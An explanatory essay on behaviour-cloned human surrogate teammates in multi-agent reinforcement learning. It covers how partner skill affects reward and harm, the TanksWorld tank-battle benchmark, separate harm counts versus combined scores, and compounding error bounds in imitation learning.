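# Human surrogate teammates built by behaviour cloning, and how teammate skill affects the safety of learned multi-agent policies

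## Why a human teammate is a problem for a learned policy

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The result is a policy, a rule that maps what the program observes to what it does next. Engineers train policies for teamwork as well as for solo tasks, for instance to steer several robots that carry one load. During training, the teammates are usually other programs. In use, a teammate may be a person, who may be slower than those programs, worse at the task, or used to doing it another way.

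Researchers who want to know what happens then usually begin with a human surrogate teammate, or surrogate for short, which is a policy that stands in for a real person. Most often they build it by behaviour cloning. They record people doing the task and use supervised learning to predict the action the person took in each recorded situation. We need some definitions before we can assess how well a surrogate built this way stands in for a person, and whether a weak teammate makes a learned policy more dangerous.

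### The formal picture

The usual model of a shared task is the multi-agent Markov decision process. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) defines it by a set of states, a set of agents, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function and a reward function. A state describes the whole situation at one moment, such as the position of every robot and box in a warehouse. At each step, all the agents act at once. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and all the agents' actions, and the reward function gives a number for how well things are going. In a cooperative task, every agent gets the same number.

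Write $\pi_A$ for the learned policy and $\pi_H$ for the human's way of playing. The expected return of the pair, in the notation of Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, is

$$U(\pi_A, \pi_H) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ is the pair of actions at that step, $R$ is the reward, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for a little less. The $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over all the luck involved, in the world and in the players' choices.

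$U$ has two arguments, so the return of $\pi_A$ is undefined until the partner is specified. If the partner's policy is fixed, any $\pi_A$ that maximises $U$ is a best response to it, and there may be several. A fixed partner is part of the environment for the learned policy. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states formally that the transitions one agent faces depend on the policies of all the others. Changing the partner therefore changes the learned policy's environment, even if the walls and boxes stay in place.

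In self-play, a policy trains with copies of itself, so the training algorithm increases $U(\pi, \pi)$. With a human partner, the policy achieves $U(\pi, \pi_H)$, which the training did not optimise. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those it meets in use. A change of artificial partners can also cause it. Lauffer and colleagues train agents with one set of artificial partners and evaluate them with another. They include a small share of episodes with the evaluation partners in the training to keep the change from disrupting the agents.

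### A mistake that helps and a mistake that hurts

One obvious objection is that programs trained largely by playing one another have beaten human experts at Go, StarCraft and Dota, even though playing those experts was also a distribution shift. Why did that shift not make the programs fail?

Carroll and colleagues attribute this to competition and illustrate it with two small games. In each, the AI moves left or right, then the human moves left or right, and the game ends with a payoff to the AI. In the competitive game, the human wants that payoff to be as low as possible. The AI assumes the human will play perfectly and goes right, which guarantees it at least 3. The human errs, and the AI gets 7. In the other game, both players receive the same payoff. The AI goes left, expecting a competent partner to make the move that earns them 8 each. The human errs, and they each get 1, the worst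 result in the game.

So 3 was a minimum and 8 was a maximum. In a two-player zero-sum game, a perfect policy guarantees at least a certain expected payoff against any opponent. Trained policies only approximate this, but they have done so well enough to beat champions. There is no such guarantee in games where the players share a payoff.

Carroll and colleagues stop there, but their example can be extended by putting all four payoffs on one tree, with 1 or 8 on the left branch and 3 or 7 on the right. Suppose the players share the payoff and the human picks the worse move with probability $p$ on either branch. Going left then earns $8 - 7p$ on average and going right earns $7 - 4p$, so left is better only when $p$ is below one third. The best response therefore changes with the human's skill, even though the rules, the payoffs and the human's aims stay the same. A policy trained only with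 perfect partners will always go left, even when right is better.

Self-play does little to fix this. Lauffer and colleagues explain that in a competitive game, each copy of the policy gains by exploiting weaknesses in the other's play, so training keeps exposing and fixing them. In a cooperative game, both copies lose reward when one runs into the other's weakness, so they learn to avoid it instead. The weakness remains, and a partner who doesn't know to avoid it can still expose it.

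### What makes people hard to anticipate

People choose worse moves than a planner would, and not at a steady rate $p$. They are also slower. Carroll and colleagues tested a planning program with a cloned human in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, and attributed much of its poor performance to a plan that assumed optimal movement. The speed gap is large enough that experimenters sometimes remove it. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), a study with 119 online participants, capped how often the AI partners could act so that they matched the input speed of an average player. The cap makes comparisons between partners fair, but the scores are weak evidence of how an AI would perform at full speed beside a person.

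Rivera, Lyons and colleagues (2020) point out in *TanksWorld* that even highly skilled people may act against near-term reward, sometimes by accident and sometimes because they have an objective that the reward function leaves out. A task also usually has more than one sensible solution. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) collected 225 recordings from 15 people for *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, and the paths people took often differed substantially from the single path the planner predicted.

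People also change while they play. Carroll and colleagues saw participants work out an AI partner's rigid habits within an episode and learn to keep out of its way. This helps the team, but the description above, which treats $\pi_H$ as fixed, no longer holds because $\pi_H$ partly depends on $\pi_A$.

A person can also become less safe around a learned policy. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) reports drone-racing experiments in which a five-time Swiss national champion flew ten solo time trials and finished all of them. In five races against a single learned policy, the same pilot completed 53% of the course on average before crashing out. The pilot was usually behind and took growing risks to catch up, often hitting a gate or losing control. Five races is a small sample, and the policy was an opponent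 rather than a teammate, but a model of this pilot built from the solo flights would have predicted the races badly.

### Skill, preference and convention

Skill here means how well a teammate does the task, measured by score in a stated pairing. The pairing has to be stated because the pilot in the same case finishes every race when flying alone, but not when flying against that policy.

Teammates also differ in preference, meaning what they want or which of several workable methods they would rather use. Tisnikar and colleagues give the example of a household robot whose human partner keeps leaving the bulky objects to the robot, or keeps avoiding one part of the house. The person may be following a strategy, or may be unable to lift the objects or manage the stairs. The robot needs to know which, because a plan that hands a heavy box to someone who can't lift it will fail. Tisnikar and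 colleagues model what a partner can do as a list of yes-or-no capabilities, and an action that needs a missing capability leaves the world unchanged. Capability in this sense is narrower than skill, since a person may be capable of every step and still do the whole task badly.

An observer cannot, in general, tell skill from preference, however long they watch. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats a person as a reward function (what they want) plus a planner (the process, however flawed, that turns wants into behaviour). It proves that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. Preferring simpler explanations does not solve the problem, because for any reasonable account of a person there is another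 of about the same complexity in which the person wants the exact opposite and the planner is also reversed, so the behaviour is the same.

Tisnikar and colleagues assume that both partners know the goal and the reward, so they can treat a failure to pursue the goal efficiently as evidence of inability. Experimenters who record people playing games make a similar assumption, usually without saying so, when they label a low scorer unskilled. The assumption is fairly safe when the rules are clear and players earn a bonus for doing well. I would be much more doubtful of it for a nurse or a driver, whose aims no one has written down.

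Convention is the third thing to distinguish. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, follow the philosopher David Lewis in defining it as a self-sustaining regularity that settles a coordination problem with several possible answers. Driving on the left is a convention. A British driver who has just arrived in France has the wrong convention but is no less skilled at handling a car.

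Hanabi, a cooperative card game, makes conventions measurable. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints about colour or number, so a good team reads more into a hint than its literal content. Carroll and colleagues mention AI players that came to use "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was safe to play, which no human would guess. Fukushima and Puphal compute the exact probability that each play fails, given only the literal information, and subtract the actual failure rate. The more a team's plays beat the literal odds, the more it is probably relying on conventions. (Only probably, because a partner who just happens to hint at playable cards produces the same effect.)

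Better scorers do not show a larger gap, as we would expect if convention were a kind of skill. The strongest AI player in the comparison averaged 24.16 points against 18.52 for the human games, yet its gap was 21.7 percentage points and the humans' was 26.2. The humans came from an online community that teaches its conventions, so their figures describe trained habits more than ordinary play. The gap also varies with the partner. *The Convention Gap* (2026) sorts players into beginners, intermediates and experts by average score and measures convention use separately. It found that people's risky plays beat the literal odds by 45 percentage points with human partners and by 25 with AI partners. Those were separate sets of games, so the partner may not be the only difference.

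A low team score therefore doesn't show whether the policy was paired with a poor player, a good player with different aims, or a good player with different habits.

### Why harm needs its own count

The discussion so far has covered only reward. Harm means damage counted separately from reward: hits on teammates or bystanders, crashes, and unwanted contact. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) uses the standard formulation, which adds a cost function that is never negative. The team must earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected total cost within a fixed budget. In the paper's example, three warehouse robots move one rigid load. If the load hits an obstacle, the crash is hard to attribute to any one robot, so the cost applies to the team as a whole.

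A single score that subtracts a penalty for each collision is simpler but can hide differences in safety. If each delivery earns one point and each collision loses one, a team with ten deliveries and three collisions scores 7, the same as a team with seven deliveries and none. Training on that score would not favour the second team. Rivera and colleagues avoid this in their simulated tank battle by reporting destroyed allies, neutrals and enemies as separate counts. *SafeDojo* (2026), on robot control, gives the same reason for estimating reward and cost separately: a robot can make progress on its instructions while touching something it shouldn't, or avoid touching anything but make no progress.

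A small collision penalty in the reward may also fail to make a policy safer. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026), the baseline policy had a collision term in its reward but showed no systematic improvement in collision risk. A second policy, with twice the collision weight and added terms for social welfare and predictability, became safer. Because several weights changed at once, it is unclear which change was responsible.

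The drone races show most clearly that a high-scoring policy can also do harm. Geles and colleagues ran 64,000 simulated four-drone races between policies trained by different methods. Policies that had trained alone took the largest share of first places, but they also crashed the most and failed to finish most of their races. Policies trained against a varied set of opponents were only 0.03 seconds a lap slower and had the best completion rate. Geles and colleagues concede that the policies trained alone may be the better choice if winning is all that counts.

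The researchers also found that drones that had trained together avoided one another almost perfectly, because each had settled into its own line around the course. When they raced one of these policies against copies of itself, completion fell to about 60%, so the earlier safety had depended on which policies flew together. Expected harm, like expected return, depends on both an agent's policy and its partner's, and the policy that earns the most reward with a given partner is not necessarily the safest one with that partner.

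### What a surrogate is for

A surrogate takes the place of $\pi_H$ in $U(\pi_A, \pi_H)$. In training, it plays the human's part for far more episodes than any person would, while reinforcement learning searches for a best response to it. In testing, it lets researchers measure reward and harm before anyone interacts with the machine. Cost is a large part of the appeal. Fukushima and Puphal note that evaluation with people is expensive and that researchers increasingly use clones instead. Some surrogates are explicit behaviour models, with hand-written rules and parameters. Researchers may also train with a population, a set of different surrogates from which they draw a new teammate for each episode.

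The same surrogate should not be used for both training and testing, because a policy tested with its own training partner will look better than it is. Carroll and colleagues split their recordings in two, cloned a player from each half, trained the policy with one clone and tested it with the other. The second clone is a held-out proxy, which is a surrogate built from separate human data and used only for evaluation.

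This guards against a policy that has memorised its partner, but it does not help if both clones differ from real people in the same way. In the shared-payoff tree, for example, the surrogates might choose the worse move one time in five while the real person does so half the time. Training with the surrogate favours the left branch, which earns 6.6 against 6.2 for the right. The test with the held-out proxy also gives 6.6. With the person, the same policy earns 4.5, while the right branch would have earned 5.

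## TanksWorld, where teammate skill is a setting in a safety test

In TanksWorld, the simulated tank battle, researchers can adjust a teammate's skill before measuring harm. Rivera and colleagues built it at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland and described it in February 2020 as work in progress.

Many existing safety tests for learning agents had no teammates. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) is a set of small grid worlds, each with a reward function and a separate performance function that also measures safety. It leaves out problems that involve several agents. Rivera and colleagues also thought that most of these worlds presented only the hardest form of each problem. In one, the agent should avoid pushing a box into a corner, although its reward function has no term for boxes. They call this an unknown unknown, meaning a hazard that nothing in training represents.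 A known unknown is an uncertainty that designers can describe with a model, and so can often train a system to handle. Rivera and colleagues wanted a test that starts with known unknowns and gradually gets harder.

### How a battle works

Two teams of tanks fight in a closed arena with trees, rocks and buildings. Neutral tanks wander at random and get in the way of both teams. Team size is adjustable, but the published examples use five tanks per team.

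Each tank receives a 128 by 128 pixel image with four channels. One channel shows the positions and headings of allies, another shows those of visible enemies, and the other two show the positions of neutral tanks and obstacles. The simulator shifts and rotates the image to match each tank's position and heading, so no two tanks receive the same one.

The policy outputs three numbers between −1 and 1. One sets the tank's speed, forwards or backwards, and another turns it left or right. The tank fires if the third number is above zero, though the simulator limits how often it can fire.

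The image doesn't show how skilled an ally is. Experts and beginners are marked the same way on the map, so a policy that acts on the current image alone has only a teammate's position and heading to use. It would need some memory of earlier images to detect that a teammate keeps missing or keeps driving into danger.

Allies also supply part of the image, so a teammate's play affects what the learned policy observes as well as what happens in the arena. Allies within range of one another relay sightings of enemies, and a sighting can pass through several tanks. Suppose the range is 30 metres and three allies stand in a line, 25 metres apart, with an enemy 25 metres beyond the third. The enemy appears on the first tank's map from 75 metres away, because the third tank detects it and the second passes the sighting on. If the second tank drives off, the enemy disappears from the first tank's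 map, because the third tank is 50 metres away and out of range.

### The three settings

Researchers can adjust the communication range, the numbers of neutral tanks and obstacles, and the policies that control the teammates.

A long communication range lets a team share nearly everything it detects, while a short one leaves each tank with a partial view. At intermediate ranges, the tanks have to stay close enough to relay sightings but spread out enough to cover the arena. A researcher can also train a policy at one range and test it at a shorter one, which resembles a radio becoming unreliable.

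The second setting is the number of neutral tanks. Adding more raises the risk of collateral damage, and a policy trained with two may cope badly with six. The simulator moves the obstacles at the start of each battle, so a policy can't memorise a safe route.

Rivera and colleagues describe the third setting as the skill level of teammates, but the researcher changes it by changing the program that drives a teammate. Its values are harder to rank than those of the other two settings. A range of 40 metres is always longer than one of 30, but ranking teammates by skill requires measuring their scores in a stated pairing, and the order may depend on the opponents. A surrogate that does well against tanks that stand still might do badly against tanks that attack. The 2020 paper doesn't report the measurements needed to rank teammates this way.

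### Surrogates in place of teammates

Rivera and colleagues propose replacing some of a policy's teammates with human surrogates, which researchers could build by behaviour cloning or by writing an explicit behaviour model. Their introduction describes TanksWorld as already including several cloned surrogates, but it does not give the number of players, the amount of play recorded or the clones' scores.

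Their main reason is that an AI trained with other AIs may be poorly prepared to work with people. Putting surrogates on the team would let researchers look for the resulting safety problems in simulation. They add that people's decisions in fast-changing situations are hard to model reliably, which makes unintended damage harder to avoid.

The difficulty of modelling people is also a problem for the surrogates, because they are models of human decisions. I don't think this rules out testing with surrogates, but it limits what a test can show. If a policy that never hit its own copies starts hitting surrogates, its earlier safety depended on its teammates, whether or not the surrogates are realistic. But a policy that does well with surrogates may still do badly with people.

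Rivera and colleagues use skill to represent the unpredictability of human decisions, but the two are different. A tank that never moves is useless but predictable, while an expert may do something surprising for a good reason, such as pursuing an objective that the reward leaves out. A set of surrogates that runs from poor to excellent could miss such people. In the paper's terms, graded surrogates make the teammate a known unknown, but a real person may still bring unknown unknowns.

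Rivera and colleagues also point out that people continue to need an accurate idea of what their machine teammates will do after the machines' training has ended. A surrogate with a fixed policy doesn't learn about its teammates, so it can show how well machine teammates perform alongside an unskilled driver, but not whether the driver would learn to keep out of their line of fire.

### Three counts and one score

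The simulator returns the numbers of allies, enemies and neutral tanks that each tank has destroyed, and researchers decide what each is worth. As an illustration, Rivera and colleagues give a tank 1 point for each enemy it destroys, and take away 1 for each ally, 1 for each neutral and 1 for its own death. Its reward is then

$$R = E - A - N - D$$

where $E$, $A$ and $N$ are the numbers of enemies, allies and neutrals it destroys, and $D$ is 1 if it dies and 0 if it survives. With five tanks a side and two neutrals, the lowest possible reward goes to a tank that destroys its four allies and both neutrals, hits no enemies and then dies: $0 - 4 - 2 - 1 = -7$. The highest is 5, for a tank that destroys all five enemies, spares everyone else and survives.

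Between these extremes, very different battles can produce the same total, as with the deliveries and collisions earlier. The ranking of two policies can also depend on the size of the penalty. Suppose one tank destroys five enemies and three allies or neutrals, another destroys three enemies and nobody else, and both survive. If each enemy kill adds 1 point and each wrongful kill subtracts $w$ points, the first tank scores $5 - 3w$ and the second scores 3. The second tank scores higher if $w$ is above two thirds. At a penalty of 1 the scores are 2 and 3, and at a penalty of 0.3 they are 4.1 and 3. Readers need the separate counts to redo this sum with a penalty they think is right.

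Separate counts also let researchers set rules that a fixed penalty cannot express. Rivera and colleagues mention that people might tolerate some collateral damage, prefer less, and find anything beyond a certain amount unacceptable. A fixed penalty is the same for the tenth wrongful kill as for the first, but a researcher who has the counts can set a limit, as in the cost budgets described earlier.

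Air-combat simulations show why this is useful. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares the researchers' usual reward with one that also punishes damage to friendly aircraft. In two-against-two fights, the punishment reduced friendly fire but led to notably more draws, which the researchers interpret as greater caution. They concluded that accepting some risk of friendly fire can improve combat performance, and took this as support for their usual reward. Someone who cares more about friendly losses could use the same counts to choose the reward with the added punishment.

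### When to introduce the penalty

In March 2021, three of the TanksWorld researchers, Staley, Rivera and Llorens, published *The AI Arena*. It presents software for assigning policies to the agents in a simulation and demonstrates it with a tank battle. They trained one policy with proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in each update. They ran this policy on all five tanks of the learning team and used the experience of all five to improve it.

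The opposing team ran one of four fixed policies. Its tanks stood still, acted at random, fought aggressively or fought passively. The researchers had trained the aggressive and passive policies before the experiment.

The experiment compared two ways of penalising safety violations. In the journal version, *Learning multi-agent cooperation* (Rivera, Staley and Llorens, 2022), a violation is any damage or death that a tank causes to an ally or a neutral. One training run used a penalty of 0.3 from the beginning. In the other, the penalty rose from 0 to 0.3 in increments of 0.05 spaced evenly over four million training steps, so both runs ended with the same reward function. The printed pseudo-code adds the first 0.05 before training begins, so as written the penalty starts at 0.05.

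The policy with the fixed penalty levelled off just below zero. The one with the rising penalty reached a higher score.

The 2022 paper's explanation is that early penalties discouraged exploration. An untrained tank fires more or less at random, and if its hits mostly cost it reward, it may learn to stop firing before it has learned to aim. This is plausible, but it would take a lot of wrongful hits. Assume that destroying an enemy earned 1 point, as in the 2020 illustration. A shot that destroys an enemy with probability $q$, and an ally or neutral otherwise, earns on average

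$$q - 0.3(1 - q)$$

which is negative only when $q$ is below about 0.23. More than three quarters of the early hits would have to be on allies or neutrals. That could happen if teammates begin the battle close together. Neither paper reports the hits by type, so readers cannot check.

The missing counts also make it hard to say whether the rising penalty made the tanks safer, because the published comparison uses only a single combined score. A score just below zero might belong to a policy that hardly ever fires, or to one whose kills and violations roughly cancel out. The higher-scoring policy might have hit fewer allies, or it might have hit more of them while destroying many more enemies. With the same 1 point per enemy and a penalty of 0.3 per ally, a team that destroys three enemies and two allies scores 2.4, while a team that destroys two enemies and no allies scores 2. The experiment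 is evidence that a rising penalty helps a policy earn this particular reward, but not that it reduces harm.

It also doesn't show the effect of a teammate's skill. Staley and colleagues varied the opponents, but each tank's teammates were four copies of itself, so they were always exactly as good as it was, from the start of training, when none of them could aim, to the end.

Their software would have made it easy to set up a different team. The code they printed represents a battle as a list of ten numbers, one per tank, and each number identifies the policy that drives that tank. The learning team's five entries are all the same. Changing one to a surrogate's number would have given the team a human-like teammate.

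### The experiment that is still missing

Copies of one policy may be unusually easy to fight beside, much as the racing drones that trained together had learned to stay out of one another's way. Suppose a tank often takes a certain shot during training, and 80% of its hits destroy an enemy and 20% destroy an ally. A slower teammate takes longer to clear the line of fire, so only 40% of the hits destroy an enemy and 60% destroy an ally. If destroying an enemy earns 1 point and destroying an ally loses 1, an average hit earns 0.6 points in training but loses 0.2 with the slower teammate. A policy that detected the difference would hold its fire. If the penalty for destroying an ally is only 0.3 points, an average hit earns 0.74 in training and 0.22 with the slower teammate. Even a policy perfectly adapted to this teammate would then keep firing, although its hits would destroy allies three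 times as often.

These numbers are invented, and a weak teammate could also make a team safer. A surrogate that parks behind a building contributes little to the fight but is hard to hit by accident, and one that rarely fires will not destroy many neutral tanks. We can't tell from the rules of the game alone which effect is larger, so someone would have to run the battles.

In 2020, Rivera and colleagues planned to spend the following months exploring the settings and establishing how well current algorithms perform. They then hoped to hold a competition at an AI workshop. The environment's code became public, and the penalty experiment provided one comparison of training methods. But the proposal did not measure how teammate skill affects safety, and no later paper appears to have varied teammate skill in TanksWorld. No competition results seem to have been published either.

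The same laboratory did train a policy with a cloned teammate in another game, Hanabi. Kantack (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates*, built a clone from one person's play, trained an agent with it, and tested the agent with 21 people. The tests measured game score but not harm.

The newer benchmark in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) has a design that would suit TanksWorld. It tests AI agents on three versions of each task. The agent works first alone, then with a scripted teammate who behaves well, and then with one who causes a problem, for instance by pushing for an unsafe shortcut. The benchmark scores agents only on tasks they can complete alone, so that a lack of ability isn't mistaken for poor teamwork.

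The equivalent test in TanksWorld would keep the learned policy, the opponents and the number of neutral tanks fixed, and replace one of the policy's copies with surrogates of different measured skill. Some surrogates should have similar scores but different habits, to help researchers tell whether a change in harm comes from skill or from an unfamiliar style of play. The simulator keeps a count for each tank, so researchers could tell whether the learned policy or the surrogate fired the shots that destroyed allies and neutrals. They would still need to watch the battles to assign blame, because a surrogate that drives into the path of a shot counts as the shooter's kill.

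## Cloning a human player from recorded play

Cloning TanksWorld players does not require a reward function, so researchers do not have to work out what the players were trying to achieve. It also requires no new battles, because the clone trains only on recordings. Most of the difficulties appear when the clone starts controlling a tank, because its own actions then determine what it sees next.

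### From recording to policy

A recording is a list of pairs $(s_i, a_i)$, where $s_i$ is the situation at one step and $a_i$ is the action the player took. A program can supply these pairs almost without limit, far more than people do. For example, in *A Comparison of Behavior Cloning Methods in Developing Interactive Opposing-Force Agents* (2023), Lebanoff, Paul and colleagues recorded a million steps of a simulated soldier that followed a few hand-written rules, and cloned it.

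The researcher then chooses the features, the parts of the situation that the clone receives as input. A single TanksWorld image doesn't show how fast an ally is moving. Stacking the last few images into one input supplies the missing motion. Lebanoff and colleagues tried this with their soldier, then trained the clones further by reinforcement learning. The average score was 8 with stacking and −155 without. Most of that gap comes from a few runs that collapsed, some to about −7,000. The median was slightly lower with stacking. Stacking therefore seems to have made training more stable, but the scores don't show whether it made the clone more faithful.

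Next comes the fit. The loss is a number that measures how badly the policy predicts the recorded actions, and training adjusts the policy to reduce it. *Reinforcement Learning Agent for a 2D Shooter Game* (2025) gives the two usual choices. For discrete actions, such as pressing one of several keys, it is the cross-entropy, also known as log loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

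Here $N$ is the number of recorded pairs, $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, and $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability the policy gives the action the player took. A probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, 0.5 adds 0.7 and 0.01 adds 4.6, so the sum grows most when the policy nearly rules out an action the player took.

For continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel, the usual loss is the squared error, where $\pi_\theta(s_i)$ is the single action that the policy outputs:

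$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \pi_\theta(s_i) - a_i \rVert^2$$

At each step, the simulator gives the clone the current situation, carries out the action it chooses and computes the next situation. If the actions are discrete, the researcher must also decide whether the clone draws each action at random from its predicted probabilities or always takes the most probable one. If players took a wrong turn one time in five at some junction, a clone that draws at random will make that mistake about as often, while one that always takes the most probable action will never make it. The same fitted policy can therefore play at two levels of skill.

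### Players who disagree

Squared error works badly when people handle the same situation in different ways. Suppose an obstacle lies straight ahead, and half the players steer −0.8 to pass it on the left while the other half steer +0.8 to pass it on the right. If the clone outputs $u$, its average loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(u - 0.8)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(u + 0.8)^2 = u^2 + 0.64$$

which is lowest at $u = 0$. The clone drives straight into the obstacle, which no player did. Steering +0.8, as half of them did, would have doubled the loss from 0.64 to 1.28. More data wouldn't help, because 0 really is the best answer to the question that the loss poses.

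TanksWorld's controls are continuous, so a clone fitted there with squared error would tend to average the recorded actions. A tank fires whenever its third output is above zero, so a modest difference in how often players fire can determine whether the clone is a harmless teammate or a dangerous one. Suppose the recording stores a shot as +1 and no shot as −1. If players fired 40% of the time in some situation, the average is −0.2 and the clone never fires. If they fired 60% of the time, the average is +0.2 and the clone fires as often as the simulator allows.

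A researcher can avoid the averaging by dividing the steering range into discrete settings and training with cross-entropy loss, which would give −0.8 and +0.8 a probability of one half each. But a clone that draws a new action at every step may steer left, right and left again. Its first five draws are all in the same direction only one time in 16, so it may still hit the obstacle.

Pooling players of different ability has a similar effect. Suppose an expert errs on 2% of steps and a beginner on 30%, and each supplied half the recordings. If the clone's inputs don't identify the player, it will err on 16% of steps, which is the average of the two rates but matches neither player. The expert completes ten steps without an error 82% of the time and the beginner 3%, an average of 42%, but the clone does so only 17% of the time.

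Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes (2026), in *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides*, tackle both problems by treating the demonstrators as a mixture of policies. Their clone is a diffusion policy, which starts from random numbers and removes the noise in steps until an action remains. Different starting numbers can lead to −0.8 or +0.8 rather than the average. To keep the clone playing in one style, they add a description of behaviour to its input. A vision-language model, which takes images and text, compares eight recorded episodes at a time and describes what is distinctive about each. A smaller model learns to generate such descriptions, in numerical form, from recent play. When the clone runs, it keeps each description for a set number of steps before receiving another, and a researcher can choose the first.

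In a task where a robot aligns a box, an ordinary diffusion clone succeeded in 66% of attempts. When Trivedi and colleagues tuned the new method for success, it reached 80%, but its behaviour was slightly less varied than the ordinary clone's. When they tuned it for variety, its behaviour was clearly more varied than the ordinary clone's, and it succeeded in 72% of attempts. The new method also earned more reward when playing with human proxies in Overcooked.

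A higher success rate is weak evidence of a good surrogate, because a faithful copy of a poor player should fail as often as that player does. The distance between the distributions of states in the recordings and states the clone visited fell from 0.70 to 0.05 on a standard measure, which is better evidence. The main experiments don't sort the demonstrators by ability, so they don't show whether the method copies weak players as well as strong ones.

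### Small errors in a long episode

A clone that predicts almost every recorded action correctly can still play badly. If it has an independent 1% chance of error at each step of a 400-step episode, its chance of making no errors is $0.99^{400}$, or about 1.8%.

The damage an error does depends on whether the clone can recover from it. If the clone recovers at once, it spends an average of 4 steps of a 400-step episode in error. If its first mistake takes it to a state that no recorded player reached, and it never recovers, the average is about 303 steps.

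Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the worst case grows with the square of the episode's length. Suppose each of $T$ steps costs between 0 and 1, and the clone picks a different action from the demonstrator with probability $\epsilon$, measured in the situations that the demonstrator reaches. Writing $J$ for the expected total cost, $\pi$ for the clone and $\pi^*$ for the demonstrator, the bound is

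$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

One factor of $T$ arises because a mistake can happen at any step, and the other because it can spoil all the steps that follow. With 400 steps and a 1% error rate, $T^2\epsilon$ is 1,600, which is too high to be a useful limit because the total cost of an episode can't exceed 400. With one error in 10,000 steps, it is 16. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the bound is tight, meaning that in some tasks the cost does grow in proportion to $T^2\epsilon$.

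Clones also failed in video games when they reached situations that the demonstrations had not covered. In a kart-racing game, a person drove laps of a track floating in space, and a clone learned to steer from the images. Recording more laps did not reduce its falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed how to get back from the edge. In Super Mario Bros., a clone of a planning program often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so it never showed what to do right beside one.

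Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this growth is avoidable under certain conditions. They studied cloning with log loss. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the clone's expected total reward falls short of the demonstrator's by no more than

$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

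where $n$ is the number of recorded episodes, $R$ is the largest total reward an episode can give, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that the fit chooses among. The length of the episode doesn't appear.

The proof uses the chance of a disagreement per episode instead of per step. Until the clone and the demonstrator first disagree, they face the same situations, so the chance of a disagreement during an episode is the same whichever of them is playing. The clone loses reward relative to the demonstrator only in episodes with a disagreement, and then at most $R$. When the clone is trained with log loss, the chance of any disagreement falls as the number of recorded episodes rises, however long they are. The clone with a 1% error rate disagrees in 98% of its episodes, which the theorem rules out once there are enough recordings.

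The result has three conditions. The fitted model must be able to represent the demonstrator's policy exactly. The clone must use the same parameters at every step, since a separate rule for each step would make $|\Pi|$ grow with episode length. $R$ must stay fixed as episodes get longer. If players can instead earn up to one point per step, the shortfall grows in proportion to $T$, which is still much slower than $T^2$.

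Foster and colleagues tested the prediction with neural networks as demonstrators, and gave each clone the same architecture as its demonstrator so that it could represent the demonstrator's policy. Longer episodes made no significant difference to the clone's shortfall in a simulated walking task and an Atari game. The shortfall grew with sequence length in a task of closing brackets in the right order, because longer sequences needed a more complex policy.

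Human players are unlikely to meet these conditions, because they don't always do the same thing in the same situation. Foster and colleagues prove that with such inconsistent demonstrators, the number of recordings needed can again grow with the square of the episode length when each step earns reward. The shortfall also shrinks more slowly, so halving it can take four times as many recordings instead of twice as many. Recordings pooled from several perfectly consistent players would cause the same problem if the clone couldn't tell the players apart.

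The clone may also be unable to represent a person exactly, because people act on things that no recording contains, such as tiredness or a guess about what a partner will do. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that errors can then compound again, even with log loss. Changes to the training can reduce the problem, but there is a limit to how much any efficient algorithm can reduce it.

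Compounding error can be worse with continuous controls like those in TanksWorld. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that recovers from disturbances by itself. The instability comes from feedback between an imperfect clone and its environment. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations prevent it. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites further work showing that changing the learning procedure alone can't remove the exponential growth. It studies two other changes, having the clone commit to short sequences of actions and making the demonstrations more exploratory.

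### A teammate nobody recorded

A surrogate faces a second distribution shift, which would remain even if the clone never made a mistake. Suppose pairs of people play TanksWorld, and each learns to leave the other a clear lane of fire. The researcher then pairs the clone with a learned policy that drives across the lane. The recordings don't show how a person would respond, but the clone will still output an action, perhaps another shot.

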